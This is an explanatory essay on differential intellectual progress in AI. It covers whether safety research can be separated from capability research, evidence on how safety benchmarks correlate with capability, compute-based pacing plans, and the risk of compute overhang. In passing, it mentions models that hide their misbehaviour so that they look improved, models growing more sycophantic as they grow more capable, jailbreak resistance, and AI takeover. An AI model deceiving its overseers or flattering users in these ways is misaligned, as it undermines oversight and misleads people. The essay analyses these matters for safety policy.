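# Objections to differential intellectual progress: separability, overhang and acceleration

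## What is differential intellectual progress, and what do its critics deny?

Differential intellectual progress is the proposal to prioritize intellectual work that reduces risk over intellectual work that increases it. Its supporters apply it mostly to artificial intelligence, where they want knowledge about safety to develop ahead of knowledge about how to make AI powerful. The idea grew out of differential technological development, which is older and narrower. The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced that term in a 2002 paper on existential risks, which are risks that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects.

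### Bans leak, but order can change

Bostrom started from the view that the world probably can't stop everyone from developing a technology that is feasible and lucrative. There are many independent powers, surveillance is limited, and some technologies need neither rare materials nor large factories that an inspector could find. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals can work despite a few violations, but a single violation of a ban on nanobots that copy themselves in the wild (a prominent worry in 2002) could end humanity.

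Bostrom argued that people can influence how fast various technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. Policy should therefore try "to retard the implementation of dangerous technologies and accelerate implementation of beneficial technologies", especially beneficial ones that reduce the hazards of others. In nanotechnology, that would mean having defences in place before many independent powers could acquire offensive versions. In biotechnology, it would mean speeding up vaccines, antiviral drugs and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible. Bostrom considered an advance that helps attack and defence equally to be neutral for security, unless a country "we" consider responsible makes it.

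The physicist Michael Nielsen went through this passage line by line and thinks it gives up on bans too quickly. In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, Nielsen (2024) points out that locks are worth having even though they won't stop a determined burglar. That seems right, but it does little to weaken the main idea, because an imperfect ban also delays a technology, and delay is half of what Bostrom was asking for.

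Sandberg argues in *Differential Technology Development* that many technologies develop slowly and independently of each other, so the order in which they appear is partly accidental. For instance, there is no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages, and if they had come first, the New World could have escaped massive pandemics. Other sequences are fixed, such as clear glass coming before the telescope. The proposal can work only where the protective technology doesn't have to come after the dangerous one.

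### From technology to knowledge

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon took the idea further. They worked on the risks of an "intelligence explosion", a rapid advance of AI to far beyond human ability, and they thought Bostrom's version left something out. They defined differential intellectual progress as "prioritizing risk-reducing intellectual progress over risk-increasing intellectual progress", with differential technological development as a special case. (The definition is in Michael Aird's 2020 guide to these terms for Convergence Analysis, a research group.)

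They used the wider term because a good outcome from advanced AI seemed to depend on solving problems that aren't technological in the ordinary sense, such as those in decision theory, which studies how an agent should choose, and value theory, which studies what is worth wanting. Muehlhauser had listed such problems the year before in *So You Want to Save the World*.

An AI that can rewrite its own decision procedure first needs grounds for expecting the new version to serve its goals at least as well as the old one. Existing decision theories had trouble with this because of Löb's theorem, a result in logic that limits what a formal system can prove about the reliability of its own proofs. Another problem arises if programmers define an AI's goal in terms of the objects in its model of the world. If the AI later replaces that model with a better one, the old objects may have no counterpart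 in it, and the goal may no longer have a definite meaning. Choosing the goal is also difficult. Human preferences don't seem to fit together well enough to be written down as one consistent goal, and the philosophers who had tried to work out what people would want on reflection had mostly shown that certain approaches fail.

These are gaps in understanding that no amount of work on sensors or protective equipment would fill, so a principle about technologies alone looked too narrow.

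The wider term also covers comparisons that Bostrom's narrow one doesn't. The writer Brian Tomasik used it to suggest, tentatively, that the social sciences should advance faster relative to technology as a whole. Aird warns that "progress" in this debate means any fairly lasting change, good or bad. Otherwise "risk-increasing progress" would sound like a contradiction.

### What Muehlhauser and Salamon asked for in AI

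Applied to AI, the proposal compares two kinds of work. The first increases capability, which is what an AI system can do, whether or not anyone wants it done. The second is safety research, which aims to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Much of this research concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. A highly capable system can be badly aligned, and therefore good at achieving goals they did not intend.

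Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted progress on safety to outpace progress on capability, so that we develop "safe superhuman AIs before we develop (arbitrary) superhuman AIs". Building a safe superhuman AI requires safety knowledge on top of the capability needed to build an arbitrary one. If developers reach that capability before the safety problems are solved, they will only know how to build superhuman AIs that nobody has good reason to trust.

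How hard it is to get the order right depends partly on the timeline (how long it takes until AI of a given level exists) and on takeoff speed (how fast AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it). A short timeline leaves safety researchers little time before such AI exists. If takeoff is slow, people may have years to notice and fix mistakes while working with roughly human-level systems, but if it is fast, they have to get most things right in advance.

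### An example with numbers

Differential intellectual progress does not require slow progress overall. Sandberg's clearest example is encryption. Fully developed quantum computers will be able to break nearly all the encryption now in use. Google, the US National Security Agency and others are hurrying to get quantum-resistant encryption in place first, which does not require anyone to slow quantum computing down.

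To use invented numbers, if the code-breaking computer is fifteen years away and replacing the world's encryption will take twenty, whoever has the computer can read everyone else's secrets for five years. Doubling the speed of all technology brings the computer in seven and a half years and the new encryption in ten, which shortens the exposed period to two and a half years but doesn't eliminate it. If quantum computing instead moves twice as fast and the encryption work three times as fast, the new encryption is ready in under seven years, before the computer. The world then has both sooner than it would have had either at the original speeds.

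The same calculation works for any such pair. Suppose that at today's pace the protective work needs *S* years and the dangerous work *C* years, and that someone multiplies their speeds by *s* and *c*. The protective work then takes *S*/*s* years and the dangerous work *C*/*c*, so protection comes first only if *s*/*c* is greater than *S*/*C*. A general speed-up multiplies *s* and *c* by the same factor, so it doesn't change which finishes first. A person can therefore favour fast technological progress and still care a great deal about its order.

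The analogy with AI is imperfect. Cutting the exposed period from five years to two and a half is a gain for encryption, but it may not be for superhuman AI if the first unsafe system does irreversible harm.

### A later refinement

Bostrom's definition has two boxes, dangerous and beneficial. Twenty years on, Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, tried to make the idea usable by governments and research funders. Their model was low-emission energy, whose advancement curbs a harm that other technologies cause. When they announced the paper, in *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept*, they sorted the relevant technologies into four classes:

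- Risk-increasing technologies do insidious harm or could cause a catastrophe.
- Safety technologies reduce the harm by modifying the risky technology itself. Sandberg, who also worked on the paper, gives the example of the coded locks that the United States began fitting to its nuclear weapons in the 1960s.
- Defensive technologies reduce the risk without modifying its source. Quantum-resistant encryption fits here, since it leaves the quantum computer as it was.
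- Substitute technologies provide similar benefits with less risk, as the replacements for ozone-depleting chemicals do.

This scheme is more useful in practice than Bostrom's version because it distinguishes three responses to a dangerous technology, each of which calls for different research: making it safer, shielding people from it, and finding something else that does the same job. Alignment research aims at safety technology, because it changes the AI system itself. Better screening of online DNA orders, which makes it harder to buy the materials for a pathogen, is closer to defence. The scheme can't settle every case. Nielsen reports that well-informed people disagree about whether a missile shield, for example, is protective.

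The group claimed somewhat less for the idea over time. The first version of *Differential technology development* (2022) called it a "responsible innovation principle" in the subtitle. The revised preprint calls it "one lens" for generating policy options, which governments should then weigh more broadly. The peer-reviewed version, *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al., 2024), drops the old name but keeps the classes.

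### Four premises and four objections

Sandbrink and colleagues say their approach is of practical use only if people can anticipate or identify a technology's effects and can change the timing of its arrival. They conclude that both are "sometimes viable". For AI, the full proposal also requires that delay reduce the danger and that this reduction outweigh the drawbacks of delay. Each of these four premises has its own critics.

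1. *People can tell the two kinds of knowledge apart.* Whoever decides what to fund or publish must be able to judge, in advance and with reasonable reliability, that a piece of work will do more for safety than for capability. The separability objection is that they can't, because the two are too entangled. A common form of it concerns capability spillover, the gain in capability that a piece of safety research brings about as a side effect. The doubt is older than the proposal. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) quotes the mathematician John von Neumann, who wrote in 1955 that the parts of technology are so intertwined that, in the long run, only an end to all technological progress would hold back the bad ones. Muehlhauser conceded part of the point in 2011. Most of the work on his list of problems in safe AI design would, he wrote, bring unsafe AI closer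 too. He wanted it done anyway, since without it people could build only the unsafe kind.

2. *Holding capability back lowers risk.* The usual reason for thinking so is that delay buys time to find remedies, a view that *Technology Speed Limits* (2026) describes as widespread among the leading AI labs. That paper includes a simple way to put the thought into a model: a harmful technology may turn into a good one as people work on it, and the chance of this happening in any given period is no higher, and may be lower, once the technology operates at large scale. How much safety the extra time buys is another matter, and in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a model of slowing AI, whether a given rule lowers or raises the risk depends on how productive safety research is. The overhang objection is more specific. An overhang is a stock of unused inputs, such as chips or algorithms,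 that would let capability jump once a restraint is lifted. If a pause builds one up, it could lengthen the timeline and speed up the takeoff.

3. *Someone can change the relative speeds.* Bostrom hedged on this from the start, remarking that the extent of our power over the pace of technology "depends on how we define 'we'". A government, a large company and a small charity can do very different things. The steering objection is that no small group has enough influence to matter, and some who press it add Bostrom's own technological completion conjecture, that unless research effectively stops, every important capability some possible technology could provide will arrive in the end.

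4. *Doing so is worth the cost.* Reducing risk is one good among several. Aird gives the case of a technology that is very slightly risky and would greatly improve the lives of people now alive: slowing it down would count as differential progress and could still be a mistake. Accelerationism goes much further. Its adherents hold that faster technological progress is itself the better policy, so that attempts to slow or sort it do harm. Bostrom's 2002 paper gives them some unexpected company, since it lists superintelligence among the technologies worth having early, as a help against other dangers.

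Not every supporter relies equally on all four premises. A donor who pays for more alignment research isn't slowing anything down, and so hardly needs the premise that delay lowers risk. Aird tentatively prefers this gentler approach where it is available, partly because people like new technology and open access to knowledge and will resist attempts to restrict them. A government that wants to slow the development of more powerful AI while safety research catches up needs all four premises. Both the donor and the government have to be able to identify safety research, so separability is the first problem.

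## Can safety knowledge advance without advancing capability?

People may doubt that safety knowledge can advance without advancing capability for any of three reasons. Some think the two categories are too vague to sort research into. Others accept the categories but expect most safety research to advance capability too. Still others think good safety research requires highly capable models to study, so it can never get far ahead of them.

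Safety progress and capability progress can be distinguished even when they advance together, just as doctors measure height and weight separately although the two are correlated. In 2023 OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, set out its plans for artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which it meant AI systems that are generally smarter than humans. It wrote that safety and capability often have to advance together, that it is "a false dichotomy to talk about them separately", and that its best safety work had come from working with its most capable models. But it immediately added that "it's important that the ratio of safety progress to capability progress increases", and increasing that ratio requires telling the two apart. OpenAI was in effect asking for differential progress, as Muehlhauser and Salamon had eleven years earlier.

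### Vague categories

Nielsen found that thoughtful people disagree about whether certain technologies, including missile shields, are protective. Many analysts objected to Ronald Reagan's missile shield, which looked purely defensive, because they thought a United States safe from retaliation would be more likely to strike first. A second-strike force (nuclear weapons meant to survive an attack and hit back) can devastate a country, but its purpose is to deter anyone from using nuclear weapons. Bostrom, in a 2019 paper, warned against forms of geoengineering that would let individuals alter the climate on their own. Other people consider geoengineering a defence against climate change, while some reply that it could disrupt the Indian monsoon. Nielsen noticed that people often deny that such cases are ambiguous, some because they think the technology is "obviously" defensive and others because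 they think it is "obviously" offensive.

In most of these cases I don't think the trouble lies in the words.

Everyone agrees about what a missile shield does to a missile, but they disagree about how Soviet leaders would have responded to one being built. A sharper definition of "defensive" wouldn't settle that disagreement. To call a piece of work protective is to predict its effects, including how others will respond, and this is also true of calling AI research "safety research".

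Nielsen wonders whether the category is useful but doesn't reject it. It is often clear whether an existing technology improves safety, as with flame-retardant building materials or aircraft safety engineering. The long-run effects of new technologies are often unclear, so Nielsen wants independent people to keep reassessing them. This uncertainty is a bigger problem for a plan to favour a field for decades than for a decision about one project this year. Funders can't avoid it by declining to forecast, because they still have to choose what to fund.

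### Human feedback, the standard case of spillover

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare or rate a model's answers, and developers train a second model to predict those judgements. They then train the first model to give answers that the second scores highly.

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, worked on the method at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020. He saw it as a step towards harder techniques, in which AI systems would help people judge work that they couldn't evaluate unaided. The method also turned out to help make chatbots that people wanted to use. OpenAI used it for ChatGPT, which by one bank's estimate had 100 million monthly users two months after its launch. To some in the safety community, alignment researchers seemed to have helped start a commercial race.

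In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano (2023) defended research on reinforcement learning from human feedback. He argued mainly that researchers can't get far with the harder alignment problems until someone has built the basic solution and seen where it fails. He thought the harm was limited because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well, and companies would have adopted human feedback anyway as its commercial value grew. He also thought that avoiding the research would have created an overhang. He compared delaying AI by keeping it bad at doing what people want to opposing improvements to the tax code so that taxes hurt more and voters resist them. His "wild guess" was that his own work at OpenAI, which included early language-model training, had brought powerful AI forward by perhaps a few days.

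A critic in the comments estimated that ChatGPT alone led to roughly $10 billion of extra investment in AI capability, and attributed most of that to human feedback. Christiano thought the free and convenient chat interface mattered more. He also thought the public would soon have noticed how good the models were anyway, probably when GPT-4 came out.

Christiano and the critic had fairly similar views about the money. The critic guessed that total AI investment in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, which makes $10 billion an increase of 2% to 5%. Christiano could accept that, and guessed that not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed powerful AI by one to four weeks. The critic wanted to weight the money three to five times more heavily, because more of it would go directly toward AGI, and saw a small chance that ChatGPT had changed the race far more than that.

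Christiano and the critic never settled how much of ChatGPT's success was due to human feedback. The critic pointed to Microsoft's early Bing chatbot, which seemed to have been trained without human feedback and which the critic considered commercially unviable. But this example relied on an outsider's guess about how Microsoft had trained the chatbot. OpenAI had also released two similar models, one trained with human feedback and one without, and Christiano thought the difference between them was real but modest. Other commenters warned that the models' training data might also differ. All the figures in this exchange are guesses, and nobody quantified the safety benefit.

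Another commenter argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work made no difference, and if they wouldn't have, it did harm. Christiano answered that doing something sooner or differently does make a difference, and that any harm has to be weighed against the good.

### Weighing a mixed project

A simple test makes that weighing explicit. Suppose each unit of capability needs *k* units of safety to go with it, and a project adds *s* units of safety and *c* units of capability. (These letters now stand for amounts of progress, where in the encryption example they stood for speeds.) The project helps only if

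*s* > *k* × *c*.

Suppose each unit of capability requires *k* = 2 units of safety. A project that adds three units of safety and one of capability helps, because the added capability requires only two units of safety. If the project instead adds two units of capability, it does harm, because they require four units of safety. But if other people would soon have found half of that capability anyway, the project is responsible for only one unit of it, so it still helps.

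This last step is Christiano's argument about what companies would have done anyway, and it should be applied to safety as well as capability. If other people would soon have produced half of the safety gain as well, the project adds only one and a half units of safety where two are needed, so it is harmful after all. The argument therefore helps the case for a project only if the capability was more likely than the safety to arrive without it. That is plausible for human feedback if the safety benefit lies mainly in follow-up research on how the method fails, because fewer customers would pay for that research than for a good chatbot.

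The test is also stricter than OpenAI's wish for a rising ratio, because when safety starts far behind, the ratio of safety to capability can improve while the shortfall grows. If the world has 10 units of safety and 40 of capability, and *k* = 2, it needs 80 units of safety and is 70 short. A project that adds three units of safety and two of capability raises the ratio from 0.25 to about 0.31, but the world then has 13 units of safety and needs 84, a shortfall of 71.

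Nobody knows *k*, which may well change as AI advances, and *s* and *c* have no agreed units. But researchers have measured how closely some existing safety tests correlate with capability.

### What the benchmarks measure

Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) made the first large study of this kind in *Safetywashing*, named for their fear that developers could pass off ordinary capability gains as safety progress. They studied 27 base models, trained to predict text, and 26 chat models, trained further to follow instructions. They collected each model's results on twelve capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common-sense reasoning.

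They arranged the results in a grid, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have the same average and spread. Then they found the first principal component, which is the weighted combination of the twelve columns along which the models differed most. Each model's capability score is the sum of its rescaled results, multiplied by these weights. The score accounted for about 71% of the variation among the chat models and 78% among the base models.

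Finally, they checked how far the order of the models by capability score agreed with their order on each of about two dozen safety measures. A correlation of 100% means the same order and −100% the reverse. They flipped the safety measures where necessary, so that a higher score always meant a safer model. For comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another, and the researchers counted anything below 40% as low. These are some of the results for chat models:

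| Benchmark | What a high score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understands long texts (used in research on supervising stronger AI) | 88.8% |
| ETHICS | Recognizes everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers of the kind people prefer | 78.7% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treats demographic groups alike | 33.2% |
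| GCG | Resists automatically generated text meant to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% |
| Sycophancy | Doesn't just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
| WMDP, biology | Lacks knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks largely tracked capability. Results on the other half are more encouraging for differential progress. More capable models were no better at resisting attacks on their safeguards, and they were more sycophantic and knew more that could help someone build a weapon. Work on those problems is unlikely to be capability research labelled as safety research, since capability alone wasn't solving them.

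Ren and colleagues also found that intuition is a poor guide to which safety benchmarks track capability. ANLI, an older test built from questions that had fooled earlier models, is classed as "adversarial robustness" like GCG, but its correlation with capability was 81.5%. They recommend that anyone who publishes a new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, and that researchers concentrate on problems that scaling alone won't solve.

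This is good evidence about benchmarks but much weaker evidence about research. The study tested whether safety scores rise with capability, whereas the spillover objection is that safety research raises capability. The 81% correlation on TruthfulQA may only mean that smarter models know more facts. It doesn't mean that four-fifths of the work on truthfulness goes into making models smarter.

The study also compared different models with each other, while a researcher usually tries to improve a given one. This difference matters when measuring calibration. A well-calibrated model is right 70% of the time when it claims to be 70% sure. One common measure, the Brier score, had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy across the chat models, because it combines calibration error with a second term that shrinks as a model becomes more accurate. A measure of calibration error alone had a correlation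 of 20.1%. Yet Ren and colleagues accept that the Brier score may work well for comparing calibration methods on a single model. So a safety score can follow capability closely across past models even though a particular technique improves it with capability held fixed. Ren and colleagues respond that researchers tend to abandon such careful comparisons once a benchmark becomes popular, as happened with tests of how well image models cope with corrupted pictures.

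They also left out several areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency (understanding what goes on inside a model) and the detection of hidden backdoors.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, suspect that as AI takes over more of AI research, safety will be harder to speed up than capability because it is harder to measure. For example, a model that hides its misbehaviour can look as if it has improved. They want companies to use tests and staff surveys to track how much AI speeds up each kind of research. As of March 2026, they considered it unclear whether safety teams were gaining as much from AI as other teams. They report no new correlations to compare with those from 2024.

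### Does safety research have to race ahead?

The remaining objection is that alignment researchers need the most capable models. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) presents this as an argument for racing, which means trying above all to reach AGI first. If alignment research advances mainly when the most capable AI does, slowing AI down also slows alignment research, and little is gained. One reason to believe the premise is that results from weaker systems may not carry over to stronger ones. Another is that stronger systems can do some of the alignment research themselves.

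Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum can accept much of this, because their reply is about how much time researchers have. If racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have half as long to study each generation of models before a stronger one replaces it. A safety team that finishes one useful study a month would complete twelve on each generation if a new one arrived every year, but only six on equally capable models if one arrived every six months. Less safety work would therefore be done by the time models reached any dangerous level of capability.

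They add that racing makes existing safety research less useful. Much of that research produces warnings, such as tests for dangerous capabilities and audits for hidden goals. In a model they borrow from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, development is safe as long as a developer's level of AI capability stays below the level it can handle safely. A warning that a developer is nearing that limit is of very little use unless the developer can stop. Many of the necessary safeguards also aren't technical. More capable models may help people deliberate, but they won't do much to speed up a treaty between the United States and China, or legislation in a democracy.

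The argument about time assumes that racing doesn't add many safety researchers or make them much more productive. If racing doubled the output of the team in the example to two studies a month, the team would still complete twelve on each generation despite the faster schedule. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect competition to draw people and computing power towards capability instead, and the measurement problem that worries Chan and colleagues is another reason to expect this.

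Still, their reply is a better argument against racing than for the original proposal. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted the safety knowledge to come before the dangerous capability. If much of the safety work on a given level of AI has to wait until that level exists, safety researchers can catch up only if developers stay at that level for a while.

### Sorting the work by rule

Staying at one level means holding back capability work while safety work continues, so someone still has to tell the two apart. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, published *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a plan for doing this with compute, the processing power that AI companies use. Each company would log every job on its chips, classify it as capability work or not, and publish the totals for an independent auditor to check. Companies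 would then move compute from capability research to other uses, such as safety research and serving customers.

They count work with any positive effect on capability as capability work, even if it also improves safety. They admit that "it's hard to give a crisp definition" and that there are many edge cases, but they don't think the exact line matters much, so long as nobody can use the compute on the non-capability side to advance capability a great deal.

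Westover and Sheffield (2026) reason similarly in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* They consider the boundary of capability work too fuzzy to measure perfectly, and would rather count harmless work as capability work than let capability work pass as harmless. They note that the simplest rule without loopholes would be to count everything an AI company does, but they propose exemptions, partly so that companies can spend the remaining compute on safety. They also treat work that needs little compute as negligible, which would exempt most of the theoretical problems on Muehlhauser's 2011 list.

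This rule is a sensible way to deal with vagueness. A tax authority can use a philosophically unsatisfying definition of income as long as it is hard to get around. But the rule puts good mixed projects at a disadvantage. The project that added three units of safety and one of capability passed the test above, but under this rule it would have to compete with pure capability research for a limited budget. Much of the early work on human feedback presumably would too.

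Companies would also have an incentive to relabel capability work as non-capability work. In the longer web edition of the plan, Dean and Larsen list misclassification among the loopholes that worry them most, because it can happen without anyone intending to deceive. They suggest that companies describe a random sample of perhaps thirty projects they have classed as non-capability work, and they think stronger auditing could keep the error to about 6% even if companies try to cheat. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) already includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute.

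In the plan's hypothetical example, capability research falls from 64% of a company's compute to 19%, other research rises from 4% to 11%, and serving customers rises from 19% to 51%. Larsen and Dean roughly estimate that a 15% cap on capability work, starting in January 2027, would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They think a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and want governments and companies to use the time to set up something more durable. The chips would stay in the data centres, and a company could return them to capability research as soon as the cap was lifted.

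## Does holding capability back store up a dangerous jump?

The overhang objection is that restraint stores up potential for rapid progress, and that releasing it all at once could be more dangerous than never having held AI back. In Larsen and Dean's example, the company could more than triple its capability research the day after the cap ended.

### How the stock builds up

Suppose governments forbid anyone to train a model more capable than today's best, while chipmakers keep improving chips and researchers keep finding better training methods. When the ban ends, developers can put several years of improvements into their next training run, so capability rises in months by as much as it would otherwise have risen in years. Safety researchers get little chance to study the intermediate levels of capability, and everyone else has less time to adapt.

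The argument needs two conditions, which Zach Stein-Perlman set out in *Cruxes for overhang*, from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI. The restriction has to end suddenly, through repeal or evasion, and progress has to be able to catch up most of the way to where it would have been without it. If the restriction stays in place or ends gradually, there is no jump, however much has been stored up.

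Unused chips build up slowly, because somebody has to manufacture them, pay for them and supply them with electricity, and an inspector can count them. Unused algorithms are ideas, which a company can store on a laptop, copy for free and use as soon as the law allows. But Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, remarks in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that meaningful algorithmic progress tends to go with access to compute, presumably because researchers have to test their ideas by experiment. A rule that takes chips away from researchers therefore slows the build-up of both unused chips and unused algorithms.

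### The case for hurrying

OpenAI used the overhang argument in its 2023 plans for AGI, where it also called the separation of safety and capability a false dichotomy. Of the four combinations of short or long timelines with slow or fast takeoff, it said many people at the company thought "short timelines and slow takeoff speeds" was the safest. They thought so because coordination seemed easier if AGI came soon, and because takeoff would probably be slower "due to less of a compute overhang".

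The thought seems to have been that an early AGI would need a large share of the world's computing power to run, so nobody could suddenly run a million copies. If the world waited ten years and then built the same system, a small cluster of much better chips might be enough to run it.

OpenAI's position was compatible with thinking that a long timeline followed by a slow takeoff would be better still. It assumed only that waiting makes a slow takeoff less likely, and that time with nearly dangerous systems is more useful to safety researchers than time now, when they can't yet experiment on such systems.

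Nora Belrose (2023), in *AI pause will likely backfire*, used this to argue against a pause. Most proposals for a pause covered AI software but not hardware, which is politically harder to stop because graphics chips have many other uses. The computing power that a dollar buys doubled about every two and a half years between 2006 and 2021. At that rate it would grow 16-fold during a ten-year pause and 256-fold during a twenty-year one, and all of that gain would become available for training when the pause ended.

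Belrose thought almost all the risk of catastrophic misalignment came from fast takeoffs. In a slow takeoff, people can use one generation of well-tested AI systems to help align the next, and they get more than one try. She expected a slow takeoff by default, partly because extra training compute brings diminishing returns, so a pause could make a fairly good situation worse. She also expected researchers to waste much of the pause. Before GPT-3 in 2020, alignment researchers had no general-purpose AI to study, and in her view their theories from that period had aged badly.

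Someone who thinks a misaligned AI could also cause a catastrophe during a slow takeoff has less reason to accept this trade. Even someone who shares Belrose's view of takeoff needs to know how big the jump would be.

### A three-year pause

Belrose's figure for hardware is equivalent to 1.32-fold growth a year. For algorithms, *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is equivalent to 2.83-fold growth in efficiency a year. Multiplying the two gives 3.73-fold annual growth in "effective compute", which is the compute used in training multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms.

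In this example, effective compute starts at 1 and the budget for the largest training run stays the same. Without a pause, effective compute reaches 3.73 × 3.73 × 3.73, or about 52, after three years. The table shows what happens if a three-year pause ends all at once. Since every case starts at 1, the size of the jump is also the level reached just after it. The last column shows how far AI then lags behind a world that never paused.

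| What stops for three years | Jump at the end | Remaining delay |
|---|---|---|
| Training of stronger models | 52-fold | None |
| Training of stronger models, and chip improvements | 23-fold | 0.6 years |
| Training of stronger models, and algorithm research | 2.3-fold | 2.4 years |
| All three | None | 3 years |

The pause doesn't take AI further in any of these cases than it would have got by that date anyway. The objection is about the speed of change, which depends on what the pause stops. In a three-year pause, most of the potential jump comes from algorithms. Chips matter more in Belrose's longer pauses, but exempting them from a three-year pause multiplies the jump by only 2.3.

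Ho and colleagues give a 95% range of 5 to 14 months for the algorithmic halving time, so the jump in the first row could be anywhere from about 14-fold to 340-fold. A company that raised its budget during the pause could make the jump larger. But a 52-fold increase in effective compute means that three years of ordinary progress arrive at once, not that the model becomes 52 times as capable.

Whether even the worst case in the table does harm depends on the level of effective compute at which AI becomes dangerous. Suppose that level is 10. AI reaches it after 21 months without a pause and after 36 months with the pause, so the pause gives safety researchers 15 more months. They would have to use that time well, because AI will then go straight past the dangerous level.

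Now suppose the dangerous level is 100, which AI reaches after three and a half years with or without the pause. Without the pause, researchers work on gradually stronger models the whole time, whereas with it they spend three years on today's models and six months on all the stronger ones. If they learn more from stronger models, the pause has made things worse. The objection is most convincing in this case, where the pause stops little except the strongest models and ends shortly before it would have been needed.

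The size of the jump also depends on the type of rule. The first row assumes a limit on how capable a model may be. If the rule instead limits the compute in each training run, developers can use each year's better algorithms in models that stay under the limit. Capability then keeps rising during the pause, and only the 2.3-fold gain from chips is left to arrive suddenly. A compute limit therefore leaves a smaller overhang, but it holds capability back much less.

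### Has this happened to other technologies?

In AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), Jeffrey Heninger answered the title question "No." He looked for technologies that had been improving along a clear trend, were interrupted by something external while their main input kept improving, and then grew rapidly back to the trend. He examined several hundred graphs from two collections, of 135 entries and 21 case studies, and separately considered technologies that governments had banned and later allowed again.

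The closest case to such a jump was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other things, while engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get jet engines until after 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car broke the record, and two years of extremely fast progress followed. The record still didn't quite return to its earlier trend, and progress soon stalled again. Heninger also notes that few people put much money into land speed records. In a more important field, someone might have fitted a jet engine sooner.

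Optical cables fit the expected curve best, with steady growth, a pause and a rapid recovery. But growth paused because the next generation of cables needed three technical changes to work at the same time. Progress in particle accelerators also slowed at times, until physicists found new designs. Neither case is much evidence of what happens when a government lifts a ban.

American Prohibition was an actual ban that lasted from 1920 to 1933, and industrial methods improved a lot during that time. Heninger couldn't find comparable figures for the cost of making alcohol before and after. Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

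Nuclear power gives a rough idea of what people expect when restrictions are lifted. Reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until stricter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates say that looser rules could cut costs tenfold, back to the level of the 1960s. They don't predict the millionfold fall you would get by extending the old trend to the present, although Heninger grants that the trend probably wouldn't have lasted that long.

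Warships are a possible counterexample. The great powers limited their battleships by treaty after the First World War. Aircraft then improved, and during the Second World War the United States built aircraft carriers very quickly. But the country was fighting Japan and would have built many ships even without the treaty.

The hundreds of graphs make Heninger's "No" sound more decisive than it is. The strength of his evidence depends on how many of them include an outside interruption that later ended while the main input kept improving. Heninger doesn't give that number, and it may well be small. In the one case he describes that clearly fits, progress did speed up afterwards.

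AI may also be unusual because its main input, computing power, gets cheaper so reliably. Heninger's best reply is that AI companies buy a large share of it, so a ban on stronger AI could reduce demand for AI chips and slow their improvement. Makers of record-breaking cars, by contrast, were a negligible part of the market for jet engines. Investors and talented people might also leave the field, and some might not return. The effect depends on the kind of restraint. Under a plan like Larsen and Dean's, companies would keep buying chips to serve their customers, so demand might hardly fall.

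Heninger also doubts that the restriction would end all at once. In 1974, American biologists halted experiments that combined DNA from different organisms. The next year they replaced the halt with strict guidelines, some of which they later relaxed. Temporary restrictions often last, and people who win one usually have the influence to extend it. These tendencies make a sudden planned end less likely, but they give little protection against a sudden collapse, for instance if war breaks out and one side abandons the agreement.

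### Does the jump outweigh the delay?

Supporters of a pause reply that its main effect is to postpone dangerous AI, and that an overhang is a side effect. The side effect could be larger than the main one, but anyone who claims this has to show more than that some catching up will occur.

They can add that catching up takes time, because developers have to build larger clusters, run the training and fix what goes wrong, and some of these steps can't begin until others are finished. Compressing a ten-year takeoff into one year would be a serious loss, since researchers would have much less time with the stronger models. But if the takeoff would have lasted only two years anyway, and using up the overhang takes one, researchers lose one year, which may be less than the pause gained them. The people most worried about AI often expect a short takeoff, so they have less to lose from an overhang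 than Belrose does.

A further problem with OpenAI's version of the argument is that a short timeline can still leave a large compute overhang. If someone discovers how to build AGI when companies have bought far fewer chips than they could afford, those companies can scale it up at once.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make related points in *Isn't it important to race ahead because of "hardware overhang"?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book on the dangers of superhuman AI. If building an AI takes more computing power than running it, the chips that trained the first one can run many copies as soon as training ends. An AI that at first needs a large part of the world's chips may also be clever enough to find more efficient algorithms. There seems to be a lot of room for improvement, since a modern data centre uses as much electricity as a small city and a human being uses about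 as much as a large light bulb. In either case, a takeoff could speed up even without a pause beforehand.

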